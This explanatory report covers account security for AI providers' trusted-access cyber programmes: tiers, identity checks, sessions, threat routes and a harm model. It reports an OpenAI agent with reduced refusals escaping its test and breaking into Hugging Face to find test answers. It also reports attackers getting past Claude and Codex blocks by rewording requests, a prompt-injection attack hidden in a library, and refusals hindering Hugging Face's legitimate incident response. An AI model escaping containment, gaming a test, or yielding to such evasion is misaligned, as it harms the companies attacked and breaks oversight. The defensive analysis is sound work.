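# Account security for trusted users of AI cyber tools

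## Why some security professionals get AI models with fewer restrictions

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read computer code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. Security professionals use this ability to repair systems, but criminals can use it to break in, so the companies that build the models train them to refuse many requests about hacking. The companies also run safety classifiers, automated systems that read requests or answers and flag or block those that look harmful. The trained refusals, the classifiers and the companies' usage rules make up a model's safeguards.

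In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, set up trusted access programmes, which relax the cyber safeguards on their AI models for people and organisations they have vetted. These trusted users can get work from the models that the companies refuse to everyone else, so their accounts are worth stealing. Account security covers how the company checks an applicant's identity, how the account's owner signs in and stores keys, who else may share the access, and how the company watches for misuse.

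### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. Suppose a hospital's security team reads about a new vulnerability in its web server and installs a patch to fix it. The most reliable way to test the patch is to run a working exploit against a patched copy of the server and check that it fails. An extortion gang needs the same code to attack hospitals that haven't installed the patch.

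Malware, software written to do harm, raises the same difficulty. An analyst who finds an unknown program on a company laptop will ask what it does, which servers it contacts and how it avoids antivirus tools. A criminal who wants to copy the program would ask the same questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the simpler example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may lead to a patch or to a break-in.

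The two cases differ in who owns the machine, whether the owner agreed to the test, and what the person will do with the answer. A reader can't confirm these facts from the text, since an attacker can claim to have permission just as a defender can.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two demonstrations involving a published vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The first request was for a proof of concept, a small working exploit that shows the flaw is real. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or declined, and offered harmless substitutes such as a version scanner. On a trusted user's account, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it. The second request was to run that exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5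 declined this even for a trusted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant OpenAI had trained to refuse less, built a tool to do it.

Nothing in the second request showed who owned the address. OpenAI had begun deciding whether to help based on the standing of the account instead of the wording of the request. The company had argued for this a month earlier in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), where it wrote that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The alternative is to keep tuning the classifiers, but no classifier can distinguish an attacker from a defender if the attacker writes exactly as a defender would.

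### What refusals cost Hugging Face

The usual objection to strict safeguards is that they hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The best-documented case occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

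According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted AI to read the log because people would have needed days to work out what the agent had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

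To analyze the log, the team had to send a model large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, along with traces of the channel the intruder used to control the compromised machines. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, from leaving the company.

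Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had failed it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

Critics of AI safeguards quickly cited the case. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said a security team cannot work during an incident with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business relies on openly downloadable models.

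Still, the argument has some merit. According to Forlini, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and attackers can download it without anyone's permission. Safeguards on a hosted model deny attackers only the capabilities that freely available models lack. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Sacks did. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

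It is hard to say how much harm the refusals did. The team finished its analysis quickly, and its disclosure gives no figure for the time lost on the commercial models. A smaller organisation without the hardware or staff to run a large model would probably have fared worse.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was its own agent, a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The models were running with reduced cyber refusals in an internal test of hacking ability. They escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The incident involved no account thief or trusted user. But it is about as good an argument for strict safeguards as against them, because it showed what current models can do to a real company when their refusals are reduced.

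OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the intrusion had ended. By Forlini's timeline, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications to the lowest tier of its *Cyber Verification Program* within two days and to the next tier up within two weeks, though reviews for the higher of these tiers are running late. A security team that waits for an emergency before applying may therefore not get a decision until it is over.

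### How the programmes grew

OpenAI was the first to start, launching Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as its most cyber-capable model up to then. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce friction, and teams that needed more permissive models could request an invitation. In April OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first in a line of models with a lower threshold for helping with security work.

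Anthropic started with a few large organisations and its strongest model. On 7 April it opened Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to the unreleased Claude Mythos, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). About 50 partners took part at first. CyberScoop later reported that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries, and that the model had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it had no safeguards it considered both strong and precise enough. *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other developer had such safeguards either.

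On 9 June Anthropic began selling the model more widely, in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, blocked cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Later that month, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards, the US government used export controls to stop the distribution of both models, according to Forlini. An AI company that loosens the safeguards on its public model to help defenders therefore risks government restrictions as well as bad publicity.

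Restricting the public model more than the one for vetted users gives AI companies a new kind of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the companies now help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools, in a field where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI had already said that no central body should choose who gets to defend themselves, and that it would rely on objective criteria such as identity checks and automate them over time. However, OpenAI still sets those criteria and decides who gets access.

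On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its scheme under the name Daybreak, with a broad tier called Blue and a narrower one called Red. Blue removed the system-level classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's own trained refusals. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at certain specialised tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login, under different levels of access. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. On these most dangerous requests, a Blue account was barely more permissive than an ordinary one, and nearly all of the change came with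 Red. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with the kind of work that Red exists for, so the figures do not measure how much Blue helps with reading logs or analysing malware.

Until 6 October, Anthropic's second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, offered vetted defenders a single level of access on the Opus and Sonnet models. The company then divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cyber work, including harmless work flagged by mistake, and that people who need more access can apply.

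The table sets out the tiers on offer in late 2026, from OpenAI's terms for Daybreak and Anthropic's for its own programme.

| Tier | What it opens | Who may apply | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches | Adult individuals, companies and governments | Work on systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test; resale; use by customers or other outsiders |
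| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on newer general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research; GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval | Businesses and other enterprises only | The same activities as under Blue |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Mass destruction of data or devices; denial-of-service attacks; physical damage; extortion; election interference; any request with a stated malicious intent |
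| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent) and exploit development | Organisations only | The same activities as under Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only, after a review in collaboration with the US government | The same activities as under Defense Access |

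Anthropic gives every tier its current Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and adjusts how much cyber work they will do. OpenAI also limits which models come with reduced safeguards. A Blue user who selects GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as the public, and has to go back to a model such as GPT-6 Sol to get different ones. Both companies warn trusted users that legitimate work may still be blocked.

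Google and Microsoft run narrower programs of the same kind. On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Google has since started the Fairwind Program, which pairs CodeMender with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the program prioritizes. Microsoft restricts its model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to customers of a security product codenamed MDASH, and reviews each customer. It also trained the model to patch flaws and to decline offensive tasks such as deploying malware, according to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*.

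Putting a tool between the user and the model lowers the risk in a way that vetting alone does not. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the risk is highest when a person can prompt and steer the model directly, while someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less ability to steer it. Anthropic uses this method in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of findings. But a penetration tester has to try things, look at the results and try again, which a list of suggested patches doesn't allow. Direct access will therefore stay in demand, and it will still be necessary to know who is using it.

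### From a person to a model's answer

Five terms describe how a company connects a person to an account, and the example of a bug bounty hunter can introduce them. A bug bounty hunter is a freelancer who earns rewards by reporting flaws to the companies that own the software. Suppose she applies for Defense Access as an individual. Anthropic tells such applicants to have a government photo ID ready, and a phone in case it asks for a live selfie. Identity verification is this check, usually made once, that an applicant is the real person or organisation they claim to be.

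The next morning she signs in with a credential, which is anything that proves a right to use the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key on a physical device. The provider checks the credential at every sign-in, a step called authentication. This establishes only that the person signing in has what the account's owner should have. If the account requires only a password, anyone who has obtained hers can authenticate, even though she showed the provider her passport the day before.

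Once she has logged in, the provider's server opens a session, a period during which she doesn't have to prove her identity again. Her browser stores a session token, a piece of data it sends with each request. Anyone who holds the token can use it. When she asks for help with a piece of malware, the server checks what her account is allowed to do, a step called authorisation. Her account has Defense Access, so the request goes through with fewer blocks, but a request for exploit development that requires Red Team Access should still be refused.

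Security professionals also call work "authorised" when the owner of the target system has agreed to it. A trusted user needs both kinds of permission. The provider can check its own records for the first, but mostly relies on what the user tells it for the second.

Companies can check a user's identity separately from the security of their account, as OpenAI does. A person in its programme can remain identity-verified while OpenAI suspends their access because the account's sign-in settings have fallen below the required standard, and the company is no longer satisfied that other people cannot get in.

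The company vets a person, and from then on it deals with that person's account. The account acts through a session or, when a program uses the model without anyone signing in, through an API key, a secret string that the program sends with each request. A failure at any of these stages can give the model's answers to the wrong person. An impostor can pass the identity check under a false name, take over the account of someone who passed it honestly, or copy a session token or API key without taking over the account.

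Many trusted users get access through an organisation. The AI company approves the organisation, and an administrator there decides who gets access. In OpenAI's programme, access is off by default, and an owner must enable it for particular people or for a particular API project, which is a separate compartment with its own keys. Anthropic's larger customers similarly assign access by role or workspace. On Anthropic's Team plan, which small groups use, approval covers every user and nobody can limit it to particular people. In each case, the AI company relies on someone else's judgement about people it may never have checked itself.

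The model then applies whatever refusals remain at the account's access tier. It receives each request under the account's permissions and cannot independently verify whether the owner, a colleague or a thief typed it.

The last safeguard is monitoring correctly signed-in accounts for misuse. It depends on data retention, which means the provider keeps prompts and answers for a period so that it can investigate. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its programme except organisations with an exemption. By default, it also requires that human reviewers can examine the flags its automated systems raise. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which many companies use Claude, does not yet support that review, and for now only customers with an exemption can use the programme there.

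## What an attacker gains from a trusted user's account

Trusted access can reach the wrong person in five ways, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

### How access reaches the wrong hands

In an account takeover, an outsider signs in as the owner, typically with a stolen password or by abusing the password reset process. A thief can also get in without signing in by copying a session token or an API key. Sometimes the owner signs in as usual, then lends or sells the access. An impostor passes vetting under a false or borrowed name and controls the account from the start. A professional whom the company vetted correctly may also later use the access for crime.

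| Route | Controls that address it | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | Passkeys or hardware security keys; account recovery that doesn't rely on email or text messages; sign-in alerts | A weaker way in remains open, such as a flaw in the provider's own login |
| Stolen session token or API key | Short sessions; keys that expire within days, or no stored keys at all; limits on which network addresses may use a key | Malware on the owner's machine copies the replacement too |
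| Access lent or sold | Contract terms; caps on the number of users; monitoring for signs of a second person | The owner can pass any sign-in check on the buyer's behalf |
| Impostor who passed vetting | Identity verification; business registration; evidence of past work | After approval, the impostor signs in as correctly as anyone else |
| Genuine user who turns | Background checks; monitoring; withdrawal of access | There may be nothing to find until the misuse begins |

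The companies' published security requirements deal mostly with the first two rows. Even for those, replacing a stolen credential may not be enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who offered cheap access to AI models and got their customers to install fake versions of tools such as Claude Code. The software stayed on the customers' machines, so when a customer reset a compromised account, the software sent the new session to the criminals too.

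A strong sign-in method can't stop a trusted user from selling access to their account, because the seller can touch the security key whenever the buyer needs a new session. Anthropic limits the possible damage by capping Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, although it can't tell from these caps whether two people are sharing a seat. It counts every administrator towards the cap and cuts off all of an organisation's workspaces if the total exceeds it.

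Vetting has trouble with the last row because criminals can have real professional records. One extortionist in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into. Anthropic identified two operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. Anthropic doesn't describe any of these people as trusted users. Still, the evidence it accepts from applicants for Red Team Access, such as certificates and published research, mainly shows skill, which these attackers had to some degree.

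### What the intruder gets

According to Anthropic, anyone who steals AI credentials can sell them, use computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, because the provider attributes the activity to the rightful owner. This is true of any paying customer's account. A trusted user's account also gives the attacker looser safeguards, a history that makes attack work look ordinary, and whatever the owner has stored in the account or connected to it.

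How much an attacker gains from the looser safeguards depends on the account's tier. Individuals can get only the lowest tiers, so a freelance bug hunter's account is a less valuable target than the account of an employee whose organisation has a higher tier. At OpenAI, the account's label doesn't always show which safeguards apply. A Blue user can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their workspace is approved for Daybreak Red. Otherwise, they get the public safeguards on that model.

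The value of an account's reputation is harder to estimate. A French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's cases built a tool that rotated his requests among stolen keys, which mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. This should hide little on most accounts, because scanning government networks would be unusual for a florist, for example, but it might be routine for a penetration tester. A penetration tester's history may therefore hide an intruder from automated monitoring and from a human reviewer who sees that the account belongs to a verified professional. This is an inference, because the keys in Anthropic's cases belonged to ordinary customers.

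An attacker also gains access to the account's contents. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) warns that an account can accumulate sensitive professional material over time and become central to a set of connected tools. For a security researcher, this material may include a client's source code, a draft report on an unpatched flaw, or logs from a break-in that contain working passwords. Criminals already look for such material. The extortionist who claimed the bug bounties also appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions to prepare attacks on particular companies. If the owner has connected the account to a code repository or allowed it to run commands, the attacker may also reach the repository or the systems where those commands run.

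An attacker who takes over a trusted user's account still faces some limits. In May 2026 OpenAI said that for users with its general level of trusted access, safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards for trusted users, so an attacker gets no extra help with dangerous biology, for example. OpenAI also restricts API access to GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses, so a stolen key shouldn't work with that model from anywhere else.

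Other limits, such as the ban on unauthorised attacks, depend largely on the user's word. A thief can lie, or break a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI logs that attackers left behind, found that some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files to get past safeguards.

### Who goes after security researchers

State-backed hackers were targeting security researchers long before anyone offered those researchers special AI models. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group described a North Korean campaign in which attackers posed as fellow researchers, using a research blog and several Twitter accounts. They asked their targets to collaborate on a vulnerability, then sent them a programming project containing malware. Some victims got infected just by visiting the blog, even though their Windows and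 Chrome software was up to date.

Google reported in September 2023 that the same group was active again. In one case the attackers talked with a researcher for months and moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. They then sent a file that exploited at least one unknown flaw in a popular software package. In both 2021 and 2023, the attackers were probably after the researchers' own work, because it could include unpublished vulnerabilities ready to use in attacks.

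Other criminals exploit security researchers' habit of downloading code to study flaws. In January 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a fake proof of concept for a recent Windows flaw. Researchers who downloaded it got a program that stole information from their computers.

Attackers still approach their targets through conversation. In August 2026 the North Korean group Kimsuky posed as the organisers of a cybersecurity conference in Seoul and invited a Ukrainian security expert to speak (Antoniuk, 2026, *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war*). The first email contained true details about the conference and an offer to pay for travel, but no link or attachment that a filter could catch. Genians, the South Korean company that uncovered the campaign, said most of the attacks it observed had failed, and it thought the group wanted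 information about the war. Attackers seeking cryptocurrency have approached software developers in a similar way (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*).

AI tools have given attackers a way to compromise a user's machine without talking to the user. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an attack on people who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to look for vulnerabilities. The attacker hides instructions in an open-source library, and when the user asks the AI to assess the library, the instructions cause the AI to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Most people can avoid unfamiliar code, but reading it is a large part of a security researcher's job.

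None of these campaigns aimed to steal trusted access to an AI model. The evidence that attackers want such access comes from Anthropic, which says that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel booking platforms broke into an AI vendor's testing system and took the vendor's API keys. It then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it failed after trying more than a dozen ways. However, outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos through a contractor in April 2026.

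Some attackers know how to deceive researchers, and some want access to restricted models. No published case yet shows a group that fits both descriptions, but combining them is not inherently difficult.

### A hypothetical compromise

The following case is invented, but most of its steps have counterparts in the campaigns above. Mara is a freelance researcher with an individual tier of trusted access. She signs in with a hardware security key, which OpenAI now requires of individual trusted users, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

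On day 1 Mara receives an invitation to speak at a real conference. She could check it by writing to the organisers at the address on their website, but the details are right and there is nothing to click, so she replies. Over the next two weeks her contact moves the conversation to a messaging app and shares some competent notes on a software crash. The contact's profile is only a few months old, and the contact makes an excuse whenever she suggests a video call. These are warning signs, but neither is rare among security people.

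On day 15 the contact asks Mara for her opinion on a small project. She normally opens strangers' code on an isolated machine, but this person no longer feels like a stranger, so she opens the project on her work laptop. Her antivirus program raises an alert. She studies malware for a living and sees such alerts every week, so she dismisses it. The malware copies the session token from her browser. Her security key can't stop the attacker from using the token, because the key was needed only when she signed in that morning.

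The intruder looks around before using the model. He finds a client's source code in Mara's saved conversations, along with her analysis of two flaws that the client hasn't fixed. He copies everything in less than an hour. The provider sends no sign-in alert because nobody has signed in. It could notice that one session is active on two networks, but Mara often uses a VPN, a service that makes her traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

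From day 16 the intruder uses the model on his own targets. He keeps to Mara's usual pace because a jump in volume may give him away. Other signals are harder for him to hide. The requests concern companies she has never mentioned, they arrive while she is normally asleep, and several are for exploits that her tier doesn't cover, which the safeguards block. Each signal has an innocent explanation, but the combination might justify a call to Mara if anyone at the provider is looking at them together.

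On day 25 Mara finds that most of her weekly usage allowance has gone by Monday afternoon. She reports it, and the provider ends every session and suspends her trusted access. She has to wipe the laptop before signing in again, or the malware will copy the new token. She also has to tell her client that an unidentified person has known about the two flaws for ten days. That exposure may cost the client more than the rest of the incident, and suspending Mara's access does not undo it.

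### A simple model of the harm

A short formula shows which parts of Mara's case a provider can change:

expected harm per year = n × p × T × Δ

Here n is the number of trusted accounts, and p is the chance that an outsider compromises a given account within a year. T is how long the intruder keeps access, and Δ is the harm the intruder does per unit of time beyond what they could have done without the account. Strong authentication lowers p, while monitoring and quick suspension lower T. Narrow tiers lower Δ because they give the intruder less to use.

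As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company has 2,000 trusted accounts, each with a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. The company should expect 10 compromises a year (2,000 × 0.005). If each intruder stays for 20 days, that makes 200 days of intruder access. Better sign-in methods that cut the yearly chance of compromise to 0.01% would reduce the total to 4 days. If the company kept its existing sign-in methods but evicted intruders after 2 days, the total would be 20 days.

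The chance of having at least one compromise behaves differently. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all of them survive the year is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance per account (illustrative) | Expected compromises among 2,000 accounts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | about 18% |

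Making each account fifty times less likely to be compromised cuts the expected harm fiftyfold, but each year there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that an intruder gets into at least one of the company's accounts. To get that chance below 1%, the company would have to reduce the yearly chance per account to about one in 200,000. A large programme should therefore plan to detect intruders as well as keep them out.

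The formula leaves out several things, including that colleagues share a login system and a fault in it exposes all their accounts. Suppose the 2,000 accounts belong to 20 organisations with 100 each, and a compromise of one organisation takes all of its accounts. With the same 0.5% risk per organisation, the expected number of lost accounts is still 10 a year, but the chance of any loss falls to about 10%. The company would have many years without a loss and then lose 100 accounts at once. Losing 100 accounts may not be a hundred times as bad as losing one, since a single intruder can use only so many.

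Harm also doesn't build up evenly over time. Mara's intruder copied her files in the first hour, and evicting him on day 17 instead of day 25 would have saved none of them. A better version of the formula adds a one-off loss C for the account's contents:

expected harm per year = n × p × (C + T × Δ)

Faster detection reduces only the second term in the brackets. Users can reduce the first by keeping less in their accounts, for example by deleting old conversations and disconnecting tools they no longer need.

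Some evidence about T comes from thefts affecting ordinary customers rather than trusted users. One group in Anthropic's cases used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. These are among the most notable cases Anthropic found, so the typical theft may be shorter, but thefts Anthropic never noticed may have lasted longer.

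### Whether attackers need the account at all

Critics of restricted access argue that Δ is close to zero. If criminals can do the same work with an ordinary account or a model they have downloaded, a stolen trusted account adds nothing, and the rules for securing it only inconvenience defenders. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* bases this argument on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

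The best evidence about ordinary accounts comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which analyses an attacker's working directory. He had broken into a server and used it as a base for further attacks, and the server's owner copied the directory before cleaning up. It contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex and traces of break-ins at at least 14 companies. Across those sessions, Claude raised nine policy blocks and Codex raised one. The attacker described his work as an authorised security test, and when a request was blocked, he usually got past the block by rewording it.

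The attacker was not an expert. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he gave instructions as vague as "recon this", let Claude work out the rest, and once asked it to edit a CV with his full name on it. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, but Claude eventually ranked his victims by likely ransom in a file titled "Goldmine". The logs don't confirm that he was paid.

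The attacker didn't pay for the Claude installation he used. According to OALABS, someone broke into a web developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it, including Claude, two weeks later. The developer and the attacker were then using the same installation. A web developer has no obvious reason to break into companies, but the attacker still managed with an ordinary account and a cover story. Meanwhile, the OALABS researchers ran into several policy blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading his logs.

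Cisco Talos found the same pattern in a larger collection of logs. Attackers often needed only to claim that they owned the target, or that the work was for a competition or bug bounty. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. In another case, a model began to object to an attacker who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but only after it had built the basic tool he wanted.

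Both collections come from people careless enough to leave logs behind, and both contain more evidence about attackers who persisted than about any who met a refusal and gave up. The OALABS logs also involve Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS wrote. The public safeguards seem much stricter now, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced test requests on an ordinary account. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. That is mildly reassuring, although Fable had been on sale for less than three months and the finding covers only what Anthropic detected.

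Common attacks don't require a trusted account. For the advanced work that public models now refuse, the alternative is an open-weight model, so what a trusted account adds depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

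Later results have not changed the estimate much. In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the same simulated network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 produced no exploit that took full control of its target, while the best models averaged 20. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines several benchmarks and found the newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

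Even if open-weight models stay equally far behind restricted ones, attackers gain capability as both improve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Someone who stole a trusted account in June to use Mythos 5 could have downloaded a comparable model five months later.

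But the models available through trusted accounts have improved as well. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network has stronger defences than the earlier ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so a stolen account would give a thief somewhat less capability than the test showed.

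The results suggest that Δ varies widely between accounts. A Blue account alone does not reduce refusals on either Astra model, and a thief who wanted it only for the model might do nearly as well with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Red account gives access to both Astra models with fewer refusals, and no open-weight model in these tests came close to them. The thief gains a head start of roughly half a year, during which defenders may not yet have fixed the flaws that the newest models can find. Access to each model loses this value as open-weight models catch up, but the companies keep adding new models to the same accounts.

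Attackers' choice of models is limited evidence of which models are more capable. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes attackers who divided an operation between Claude and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their use of Claude suggests that the open model was worse at some of the work, because using Claude meant relying on a company that keeps records and can call the police. But Claude may have been more convenient, and people who steal AI keys may do so to avoid paying for access. A cautious group might well prefer a slightly worse model on its own hardware to a better one that Anthropic or OpenAI can monitor.

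How much an attacker gains also depends on skill. Cisco Talos found that novices got limited results from AI, while experts used it to build sophisticated tools. The man in the OALABS logs, who needed Claude to do most of his thinking, would probably have gained little from a Red account that he couldn't already get by rewording his requests. A group that can already find its own vulnerabilities would gain more, and is also the kind of group that would have the patience to talk to Mara for two weeks.

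But the argument from substitutes applies only to the model. No downloadable model contains Mara's notes on her client's two unpatched flaws. Even if open-weight models caught up completely and Δ fell to zero, C would remain, so her account would still be worth stealing.

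## Checking who an applicant is

Companies verify identity to stop impostors who apply for trusted access under a false name. This check would not have helped Mara, the freelance researcher in the invented case, because the man who stole her session never had to take it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run the check through Persona Identities, a firm that examines documents and faces for other businesses.

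### What an individual has to show

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells applicants to have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in hand. Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots and digital licences on a phone, so a criminal who has only a stolen image of someone's passport should fail this check. Anthropic may then ask for a live selfie, which confirms that the person presenting the document is its owner, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. Persona also runs a liveness check, which looks for signs that the camera is pointed at a living person, not a photo or recording.

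Before OpenAI checks an individual's identity, the applicant must register a hardware security key and a second sign-in method and save recovery keys, so a newly verified account never depends on a password alone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, further checks like those banks make on customers, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI may still reject someone who has completed every step.

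### What an organisation has to show

An organisation applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The person who submits the application must be an owner or administrator of the organisation's Claude account, and goes through the same document check as an individual applicant. Anthropic tells applicants to use an email address on the organisation's domain if it has one. A working mailbox at a well-known company is much harder to get than the company's registration number, which anyone can copy from a public register.

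OpenAI's application form for organisations relies more on contract law. The person signing states that the information is true and that they have authority to sign, then passes a government ID check. False information counts as a serious breach of the agreement. The organisation must also cover claims by third parties if someone misuses its credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. These terms give a company with assets and a reputation good reason to comply, but they do little to deter a shell company that its owners plan to abandon.

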